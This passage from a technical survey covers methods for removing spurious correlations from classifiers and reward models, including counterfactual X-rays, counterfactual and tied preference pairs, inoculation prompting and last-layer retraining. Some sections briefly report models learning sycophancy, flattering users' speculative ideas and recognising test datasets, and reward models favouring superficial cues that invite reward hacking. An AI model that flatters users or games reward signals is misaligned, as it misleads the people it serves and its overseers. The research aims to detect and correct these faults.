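A developer who knows the spurious direction could delete it from $z$ instead of making images. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) compared the two approaches on a simple blond-hair classifier that used CLIP's representation. Deletion raised average group accuracy from 55.0% to 66.8%, and training on counterfactual images raised it to 72.3%. Bender and Morik suggest that CLIP stores the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place, while editing the image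 changes all of them.

### Switching the view of a chest X-ray

RadCF, the generator in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, redraws the whole image, because cutting out an object or replacing a background can't turn an AP scan into a PA scan. It learns how a scan depends on the view and on the patient's age, sex and effusion status. To make a counterfactual, it uses the recorded values of these variables to convert the scan into noise, which represents whatever the variables don't explain, such as the patient's anatomy. It then changes the view and converts the same noise back into a scan.

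Training such a generator from scratch takes a lot of data. RadCF first learned from 223,414 scans from one hospital and then adapted to a second collection. After adapting on 5% of the second collection, the generator switched the view successfully 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same scans.

The edits were less successful at preserving the scans' other features. In a test of view changes, separate classifiers detected the intended view in 99.6% of the edited scans and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors, but others may be side effects of the edit, and those scans would then be mislabeled in the training data.

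To test whether the counterfactuals could reveal a classifier's reliance on view, the researchers trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, using data with an increasingly strong link between effusion and view. When RadCF switched the view, 11% of predictions changed for the classifier trained with no link, compared with 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. The AUROC on real scans stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it did not reveal this reliance.

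Adding view-switched scans to the training data lowered the flip rate under the strongest link to 11.5%. The rate for a classifier trained without any link was 11%, so by this measure hardly any of the added reliance remained. Cropping, rotating and recolouring the training scans did not achieve this.

### Why the audit needs a different generator

A low flip rate after retraining is convincing only if the audit images come from a different generator than the training images. Otherwise the audit misses the same features that the training images failed to change. Suppose a generator changes the shape of the heart and shoulder blades when it switches the view, but leaves the letters "AP" in the corner of the scan. A classifier trained on its images could stop relying on the shoulder blades but keep relying on the letters. An audit with the same generator would never change the letters, so the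 flip rate would be low even though the classifier still relied on the view.

Generated images also contain traces of how they were made, such as slightly smoothed textures. In training, these traces appear in scans where the view has been switched and the label has stayed the same, so the classifier might learn to ignore the view only when the traces are present. It would then pass an audit that uses the same generator, because the audit images would contain the same traces, but it would still use the view in real scans.

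A second generator with a different design and different training data is less likely to have the same blind spots or leave the same traces, but it can still share some of them, particularly if both generators learned from scans in which the letters always matched the view. Real images that break the link avoid this problem, which is why the tests on unedited photographs are the most persuasive results for SPIRE. The developer of the PadChest classifier could test it on the 53 link-breaking test scans, if they were kept out of the training data for both the classifier and the generator.

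## How are reward models and chat models corrected when a new bias is found?

In the earlier examples, each label belonged to a single text or image. Chat models learn largely from comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response. Neither response has a correct label on its own, so a counterfactual edit has to change what distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

### How a reward model comes to favour a style

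A reward model $r$ gives every response a score. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response $R_1$ to response $R_2$ for the prompt $Q$:

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q,R_1) - r(Q,R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones can therefore raise a score.

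*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public preference dataset. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was the format would fit these choices best by scoring lists $\ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$ higher than non-lists.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. The feature may be more common in chosen responses, as lists are here, or it may vary together with a core feature. If thorough responses tend to be long, for example, length gains some of the weight that should go to thoroughness. Both effects depend on where the comparisons come from, so collecting more from the same source does not help.

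Developers then use the reward model to train a chat model by reinforcement learning, which can greatly amplify a small bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this happens with length. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula but replaces the score with how much more probable training has made a response. Both methods pass biases in the comparisons on to the chat model.

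### Pairs in which the biased response always loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 prompts and had GPT-4o produce two versions of a response, one with the feature amplified. Both versions were rewritten, so that traces of rewriting would not show which one had been amplified. In one example of added jargon, a plain sentence about blood pressure and body weight is rewritten to include the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis".

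Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. If $\Delta s_i$ is the amplified version's lead in score on pair $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 when people preferred that version and 0 otherwise, the two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big|\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model prefers the amplified version. Ideally it matches the human rate, which doesn't have to be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree, and it can be high even when the skews match. For example, if the model and the human majority each preferred the flattering version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews would match and miscalibration would be 100%.

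Four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Across the edited pairs, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs for each feature:

1. Label the responses in existing comparisons for the feature, and select comparisons in which neither response shows it.
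2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response so that it does.
3. Pair the original chosen response with the rewritten one, and keep the chosen response as the winner.
4. Fine-tune the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. For structure and jargon, add 250 ordinary comparisons.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

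| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement in agreement with people comes almost entirely from vagueness and jargon, the only features whose intervals exclude zero. For vagueness, the researchers did the judging themselves because the prompts required expert knowledge. GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test edits from the same instructions, so the test does not measure how the corrected models would treat jargon from another writer.

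A single reward model can learn several corrections at once. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Skew towards length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9%.

Some of the benefit of such pairs may come from further training alone. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preferences, and checked each reason by adding the behaviour it described to one response and removing it from the other. In 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, they found six suspicious preferences, including preferences for padding and for restating the user's question. They then built pairs like those of Bharadwaj and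 colleagues, also checking that the chosen response was still better, and compared training on these pairs with training on an equal number of ordinary ones.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary comparisons | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
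| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Both tests measure resistance to superficial cues. On RewardHackBench, ordinary comparisons account for 60% to 71% of the gain. On JudgeBiasBench, the counterfactual pairs account for most of the gain in the first two models. The third model started stronger and gained little from either kind of data.

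### Dislike and indifference

Miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and on sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both rises are within the margin of error, but Bharadwaj and colleagues plausibly attribute them to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. Lowering both preferences moved the models away from human judgement.

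The design of the pairs makes this likely because the feature appears only in the loser, so each new pair lowers the feature's weight, even if that weight is already negative. The reductions shrink as the reward model assigns a higher probability to the right choice, but the new pairs never raise the weight. The same thing happened in Joshi and He's linear model when counterfactuals made up more than half of the data.

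To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a reward model receives only the format of each response. It learns from 1,000 comparisons in which one response is a list, and the list wins 655. A developer can add pairs in which the list always loses, or add ties, in which a list and a plain version of the same response each count as half a winner.

| Added pairs | Share of wins for lists | Learned lead for lists |
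|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 losses | 32.8% | −0.72 |
| 10,000 losses | 6.0% | −2.76 |
| 1,000 ties | 57.8% | 0.31 |
| 10,000 ties | 51.4% | 0.06 |

About 310 losses would bring the lead to zero, and any more would make the model penalize lists. Ties move the lead towards zero but never past it. Real reward models also take quality into account, which explains part of each loss, so they would overshoot less than this table shows. A developer could also balance the new pairs by adding the feature to the winner as often as to the loser.

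### Ties and single qualities

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses ties together with a second kind of pair. To make the second kind, a large language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The improved version is labeled as better than the original, and the original as better than the degraded version. These label-changing edits train the reward model to respond to the qualities that matter.

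Crome makes the ties by changing the prompt and keeping the responses the same. Suppose two responses explain the benefits of exercise, one in a numbered list and one in a short paragraph. Crome pairs both with an unrelated question, such as how to mend a bicycle tyre. Neither response answers that question, so neither should win, and the list format no longer comes with better content. The developer does not need to know which stylistic features differ, and the responses are not rewritten, so their content cannot be damaged.

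The loss combines ordinary comparisons with ties:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores (winner minus loser in the first sum), and $\lambda$ is the weight on the ties. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. A tie adds least to the loss when $\Delta = 0$.

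Before training, Crome discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence. By contrast, *Macro* kept only rewrites whose label a classifier agreed with. Crome's filter keeps the most informative pairs, but it also concentrates any wrong labels, so the pipeline has to verify the edits first.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, another public preference collection. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds tied pairs. These are the RewardBench accuracies for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B:

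| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of base model and training method, though RRM often did better on difficult chat. On reWordBench, which alters inputs without changing their meaning, the pairwise version of Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Much of that advantage reflects Crome's higher accuracy in general, because the two models lost similar shares of their accuracy on the altered inputs, 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM.

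Crome's gains might also come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote the edits. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them, the pairwise version of Crome still averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM. But Gemma-3-27B is also much larger than the reward model, so its knowledge could still explain the gains. The evidence that the ties help is clearer, because every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version with only the improved and degraded responses.

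A reward model trained on ties with irrelevant prompts might learn to ignore style only when a response is off-topic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original prompt, rewriting the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one. The ties with the original prompt gave the best results on reWordBench, while those with irrelevant prompts gave the best results on RewardBench.

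To test how well reward models select responses, Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt and let different reward models pick the best. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 21.9%; the rest were ties. But language models are imperfect judges of response quality. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three of them preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

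A developer who already knows the spurious feature can make more direct ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, take a preferred response, change only its spurious features, and let each version win half the time. This is the preference-data equivalent of giving each chest X-ray a counterpart in the other view with the same diagnosis. In their simplified model for DPO, a tie pushes the weights by

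$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two versions, $m$ is the difference in score that the model currently gives them, and $\beta$ controls how close the chat model stays to its starting point. Training moves the weights against this push. If the model already scores both versions equally, $m$ is zero and the tie teaches nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore score all the candidate ties first and train on those with the largest differences, which reduced reliance about as much as a larger random selection did.

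### Four ways to explain a trait away

The methods so far change which response wins or what the responses contain. Bhalla and colleagues, whose test for finding concepts in preference data came up earlier, compare four other ways of preventing a chat model from learning an unwanted trait. Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning. If training maximises reward with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible model is

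$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. They treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts:

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac1\beta\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x).$$

Each $c_i$ measures how strongly the response shows concept $i$, and $K$ does not depend on the response. If people's choices happen to favour an unwanted trait $u$, the sum includes a term $\log c_u$, and training makes the trait more common. Explaining the trait away means accounting for that term in some other way, so that the model has no reason to learn it. The four methods do this at different points:

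- **Filtering** removes the words, passages or whole examples in which the trait appears.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction asking for the trait during training and removes it afterwards.
- **Activation steering** adds a direction associated with the trait to the model's internal representation during training, and stops doing so afterwards.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a measure of the trait from the reward, giving $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s_u(x,y)$, where $s_u$ estimates $\log c_u$.

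Inoculation prompting seems paradoxical, but the formula shows why it can work. With the instruction $P_u$ in place, the reward that remains to be learned is, up to a constant,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x,P_u) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

The more the instruction raises the probability of responses with the trait, the less training has to raise it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its responses and the training responses mention them 20% of the time. Without an instruction, training has to make these mentions 20 times as common. If an instruction brings the rate to 20%, the model has nothing left to learn about goblins. If it brings the rate to only 5%, training still has to make the mentions four times as common, and the model will probably still mention goblins more often than it did before training once the instruction is removed.

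Tan, Woodruff and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues in a separate paper. Both papers are titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The method requires the developer to know the trait in advance and the model to follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

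An inoculated model may still learn the trait as a response to particular prompts. In one experiment in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters. On a scale from 0 to 100, the trait scored 90.6 with the inoculation prompt and 14.0 with other prompts that asked for capitals, so the model had tied the habit to the wording of one instruction. Unwanted traits can also appear under other prompts, and in the experiments on harmful advice they did so most under prompts structured like the inoculation prompt.

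### Planted traits and real ones

To compare the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding conflict. They rewrote 5% of the responses that the model learned to imitate, about 87,000 in all. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one did not. Without correction, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to standard test tasks.

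All four methods reduced the planted traits, but filtering individual words was less reliable for most traits. Word filtering suits the goblin trait, because removing a few words removes it. Formality and overconfidence are spread across a whole response, in its sentence structure and in what it leaves out, so no small set of words contains them. Filtering whole examples would have been trivial here, because it would have restored the clean dataset.

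The planted traits were easier targets than most real biases. The same language model wrote the planted responses and the examples used to build the trait detectors, which identified the traits almost perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues then tested the methods on traits that models learn from Dolci, the preference dataset they had audited, with more mixed results.

The first real trait tested was heavy formatting. Each experiment targeted one habit: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes. Reward shaping and word-level filtering worked best overall, often returning formatting to its level before preference training with little loss of ability. But suppressing one habit usually suppressed the others too, because many of the detectors responded to formatted text in general. Detectors based on sparse autoencoders were more selective, but using them removed less of the targeted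 habit.

Models learn from Dolci to comply with harmful requests, and reward shaping was the most consistent remedy across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a similar increase for harmless ones. Filtering can only remove what a model would have learned from the data, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can push the model further in the desired direction. Bhalla and colleagues left inoculation prompting out of these results because they could not get consistent improvements from it.

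Bhalla and colleagues first steered activations towards refusal on the chosen responses, but this backfired. Training weakened the effect of the refusal direction itself, as if the model had learned to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected responses, where the data were training the model not to refuse, worked better.

The hardest traits to correct were those that appeared only with certain prompts. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from flattering people who had speculative physics ideas, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising test datasets and inventing links to sensitive resources. The best method for each trait reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

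### What rewriting adds

Bhalla and colleagues did not include counterfactual rewriting in their comparison, so the case for it depends mainly on how the methods work. One advantage over filtering, as in the goblin case, is that rewriting keeps the rest of the example. In preference data, a developer can then label the original and edited responses a tie.

Rewriting can also be more specific than a detector. If a detector meant for bold text responds to all formatting, it will penalise tables too, and the mistake won't be visible in the reward. In a tied pair that differs only in bold text, both responses contain the same tables, so the tables cancel out. If the rewrite accidentally removes a table as well, a person can see this by reading the two responses.

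Inoculation prompting depends on the model following an instruction, and it can link the trait to a prompt that later triggers it. A tie avoids both problems. Its push also disappears once the model becomes indifferent, whereas with reward shaping the developer has to choose the strength and can easily set it too low or too high.

These advantages are greatest for features that a small edit can isolate, such as a word or a list. Sycophancy is harder to isolate, because removing flattery may also change how much a response agrees with the user, and agreement is appropriate when the user is right.

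Rewriting the preference data also cannot undo what a model learned in earlier training. Bhalla and colleagues filtered the questionable fan fiction out of Dolci's preference pairs, but preference training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the data the model had earlier been trained to imitate. They suspect that other fan fiction in the preference pairs strengthened what the model had learned from those examples.

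## Is fine-tuning enough, or must the model be trained again?

A developer who has made counterfactual examples can either train a new model from scratch or fine-tune the existing one. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, but fine-tuning may leave the model relying on the same features as before. Published results seem to conflict, mainly because the studies don't separate two choices.

Developers can repair a model using the original, uncorrected examples, clean examples in which the spurious feature is absent, or examples in which the feature is present but no longer predicts the label. The last kind includes counterfactual examples and real examples balanced across groups. Developers also choose whether to update all of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or only some, and whether to start from the faulty model or from one that never saw the faulty data.

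Joshi and He's linear model shows how the two choices interact. Training on the faulty data gave it a weight of 1/3 on both the core and the spurious feature. Suppose the developer now fine-tunes it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. For a single example, the squared error changes with the spurious weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_s}\,(w_r x_r + w_s x_s - y)^2 = 2\,(w_r x_r + w_s x_s - y)\,x_s.$$

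In clean data, $x_s$ is always zero, so this rate is also zero, and the spurious weight stays at 1/3 no matter how long training lasts.

| Data | Start | Core weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Faulty model or zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Clean | Faulty model | 0.50 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Clean | Zero | 0.50 | 0 | 84% |
| Half counterfactual | Faulty model or zero | 0.50 | 0 | 84% |

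Here the starting point matters only for clean data. Real networks have many more weights, and many solutions fit the same data, so their starting point could matter even with good counterfactuals.

### The case for retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) make the best-known case for retraining only the last layer. They divide a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), first trains the whole network as usual. It then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small dataset in which all combinations of label and spurious feature are equally common.

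This can only work if the extractor already represents the core feature. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced pictures. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. The network had started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

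DFR matched or came close to Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for every training example. DFR needs them only for a small validation set. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MNLI (negation words) | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
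| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 points compared with ordinary training.

The extractor does not always learn the features the new layer needs. In another experiment, without pretraining, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower picture was a car or truck, a new last layer could not recover the right class with high accuracy. It could when the digit predicted the label 99% of the time or when the lower picture was simpler. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) says the method relies on the claim that ordinary training learns features well and independently. If the extractor only represents two features mixed together, reweighting its outputs can't separate them.

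DFR also needs a balanced set. Roder and Schweighofer report 15.1% for DFR on Waterbirds without mismatched pictures, which may be due more to the lack of suitable repair data than to a poor feature extractor. Counterfactual images could provide that data.

### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, reached a much less encouraging result, using clean data. They took CIFAR-10 and added a small box to a share of the training pictures, at a position that depended on the class. After training on 47,500 pictures, they fine-tuned the network on 2,500 others that had no box. Then they tested it on four versions of the test pictures:

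- **No box**, which measures how well the network recognises the objects.
- **Matching box**, in the position that goes with the correct class.
- **Random box**, in a position unrelated to the class.
- **Random picture**, where the box stays in place and a picture of something else replaces the original. The score here is agreement with the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%, which is chance.

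A network that ignores the box should have about the same accuracy on the first three. These are the results when 60% of the original training pictures had a box:

| Repair | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| New last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
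| New last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network was right less than a quarter of the time when the box was in a random position. When the box and the picture indicated different answers, it usually gave the box's answer. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss these failures and conclude that fine-tuning had worked.

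The linear model suggests why. The 2,500 clean pictures improve the network's handling of pictures without a box, but they don't penalise a network that would follow a box if one appeared. A counterfactual picture, with the box in the position for "ship" over a photograph labeled "cat", would penalise it.

This is also why the result for retraining the last layer doesn't refute Kirichenko and colleagues. Their repair set contained waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, whereas Lubana and colleagues used the same method with only pictures that lacked the cue. The two papers are consistent if retraining the last layer works with examples that contradict the cue but fails with examples that only lack it.

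Larger training steps did make the network ignore the box, but they often left it with poor accuracy on clean pictures. Lubana and colleagues compare this to training from scratch, since large steps destroy much of what the network had learned and 2,500 pictures are too few for it to relearn what it lost.

### Forcing the model away from its old solution

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the last row of the table, comes from an observation about the weights themselves. Let $\theta_C$ be the faulty model's weights and $\theta$ the new ones. The points

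$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,\theta + t\,\theta_C, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

form a straight line between the two, and each point is a network that one can test. After fine-tuning with small or medium steps, the networks along this line usually performed well on the original data, and the networks at both ends responded to the box in the same way. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if performance collapses somewhere along the line, even after matching up equivalent neurons, the two networks must rely on different features. They support this with a proof for a simplified network with one hidden layer and with experiments on larger ones.

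Their method therefore looks for weights on the far side of such a barrier. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(D_{NC};\theta) + \mathbb{E}_t\big|1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(D_C;\gamma(t))\big| + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar f_k(D_C) - \bar f_k(D_{NC})\big\|^2,$$

where $D_C$ is the original data, $D_{NC}$ the clean data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ the usual classification loss, and $K$ the number of classes. The first term rewards correct labels on clean pictures. The second pushes the loss between the old and new weights up to about 1, which creates the barrier. In the third, $\bar f_k$ is the network's average internal representation of class $k$, just before the last layer, and the term makes that average the same for original and clean pictures.

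Tests that removed one addition at a time found that both matter. The barrier makes the new network different from the old one, and the third term steers it towards ignoring the box. The third term compares pictures from the original data with clean ones, so it provides information about the box that the clean pictures alone do not. The method's success is therefore not evidence that clean data are enough.

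The repair was only partial on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and where the added boxes varied in colour as well as position. With boxes in 90% of the training pictures, the repaired network still predicted the class indicated by the box 46.0% of the time on random pictures. The comparison also omits ordinary fine-tuning on pictures with randomly placed boxes, an obvious alternative that might have made the special method unnecessary.

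### Fine-tuning on counterexamples

The CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to that missing comparison. They varied how many pictures they used to repair the classifier that associated a patch with cars, both with counterexamples (patched pictures of other things) and with the same pictures without the patch. The table gives the flip rate after each repair, starting from 33.5%:

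| Repair pictures | With counterexamples | Same pictures, no patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| 50 | 10.1% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 25.7% |

Adding more counterexamples improved the results, while going from 10 to 200 clean pictures brought no further improvement. With 50 pictures, the counterexamples did better than the clean pictures in all five training runs, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Both arms of the experiment updated the same model in the same way, so the difference comes from the data.

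Fine-tuning on a few examples can make a model forget other things. Zhang and colleagues limited this by mixing in 5,000 ordinary training pictures per epoch and penalising large changes in the model's outputs. Román Jaimes mixed ordinary sentence pairs into each epoch for the same reason. When Zhang and colleagues applied their updates to a model that had never learned the fault, overall accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point.

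The experiment did not include a model retrained from scratch. The closest comparison is the checkpoint from before the patched cars entered the training data. This model lacks the fault, and its flip rate is 1.2%. After fine-tuning on 200 counterexamples, the flip rate is still a few points higher than that, and it is unclear whether more counterexamples would close the gap.

Training the whole model again doesn't help if the data are poorly chosen. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model used to search for the best location in an artificial five-dimensional landscape wrongly ranked one region above another. Refitting it with ten extra observations from random locations corrected the ranking in none of 19 runs, while refitting it with five from the neglected region corrected it in all 19.

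### Repairs that keep the uncorrected data

Some developers remove a spurious feature from inside the model and then continue training on the old data. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested this on image classifiers that first score a picture for concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and then combine the scores into a prediction. Six people inspected the concepts and removed those that seemed spurious.

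The two types of classifier also differed in which weights the repair could change. For PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches, Enouen and Galhotra fine-tuned the whole model. For Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words scored by CLIP, they retrained only the final linear layer. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
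| Remove concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove, retrain on the same data | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove, retrain on reweighted data | 74.2% | 55.6% |
| Remove, retrain on reweighted and augmented data | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone made the second classifier worse, probably because it had few concepts and made little use of the useful ones. Retraining on the unchanged data brought background concepts back under other names. After people removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the classifier began to use "water" for waterbirds, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds.

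The last row adds rough counterfactuals, made by blending or pasting images of the unwanted concepts into pictures that lacked them and keeping the label. These helped PIP-Net but not Post-hoc CBM, where the improvement came from reweighting. Both reweighted versions of Post-hoc CBM had standard deviations of about 15 points. Still, in both columns, changing the data had a larger effect than retraining on the old data.

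A study of chest X-rays supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than the paper suggests. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image model made of layers of attention heads, which determine which parts of an image the model combines. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, instead of on the lungs. They then fine-tuned the model on X-rays with the text still in place. After they updated all 12 layers, the head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of those 123 images.

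Muhumuza and Kalenzi think the head kept attending to the text because the text helped predict the diagnosis, so training did not suppress this behavior. But the head already attended to text after pretraining on ordinary photographs, before any training on X-rays. A head can also attend to text without the diagnosis depending on it. Switching off the head in a classifier trained on X-rays changed 4.9% of predictions for images where it attended to the corner and 5.2% for the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that other heads carry the same information, but the text may also have had little influence on the diagnosis. Erasing the text and measuring how often the diagnosis changed (the flip rate) would have been more informative. They also did not fine-tune a model on X-rays without the text, which would have been the most useful comparison.

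### Which layers hold the fault

If a spurious feature affected only one layer, a developer could retrain only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for such a layer in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and trained them on two versions of each of three datasets. A feature such as the background predicted the label in one version but not in the other. They trained some blocks on one version and the rest on the other to measure how much each part of the network contributed to the extra errors the feature caused.

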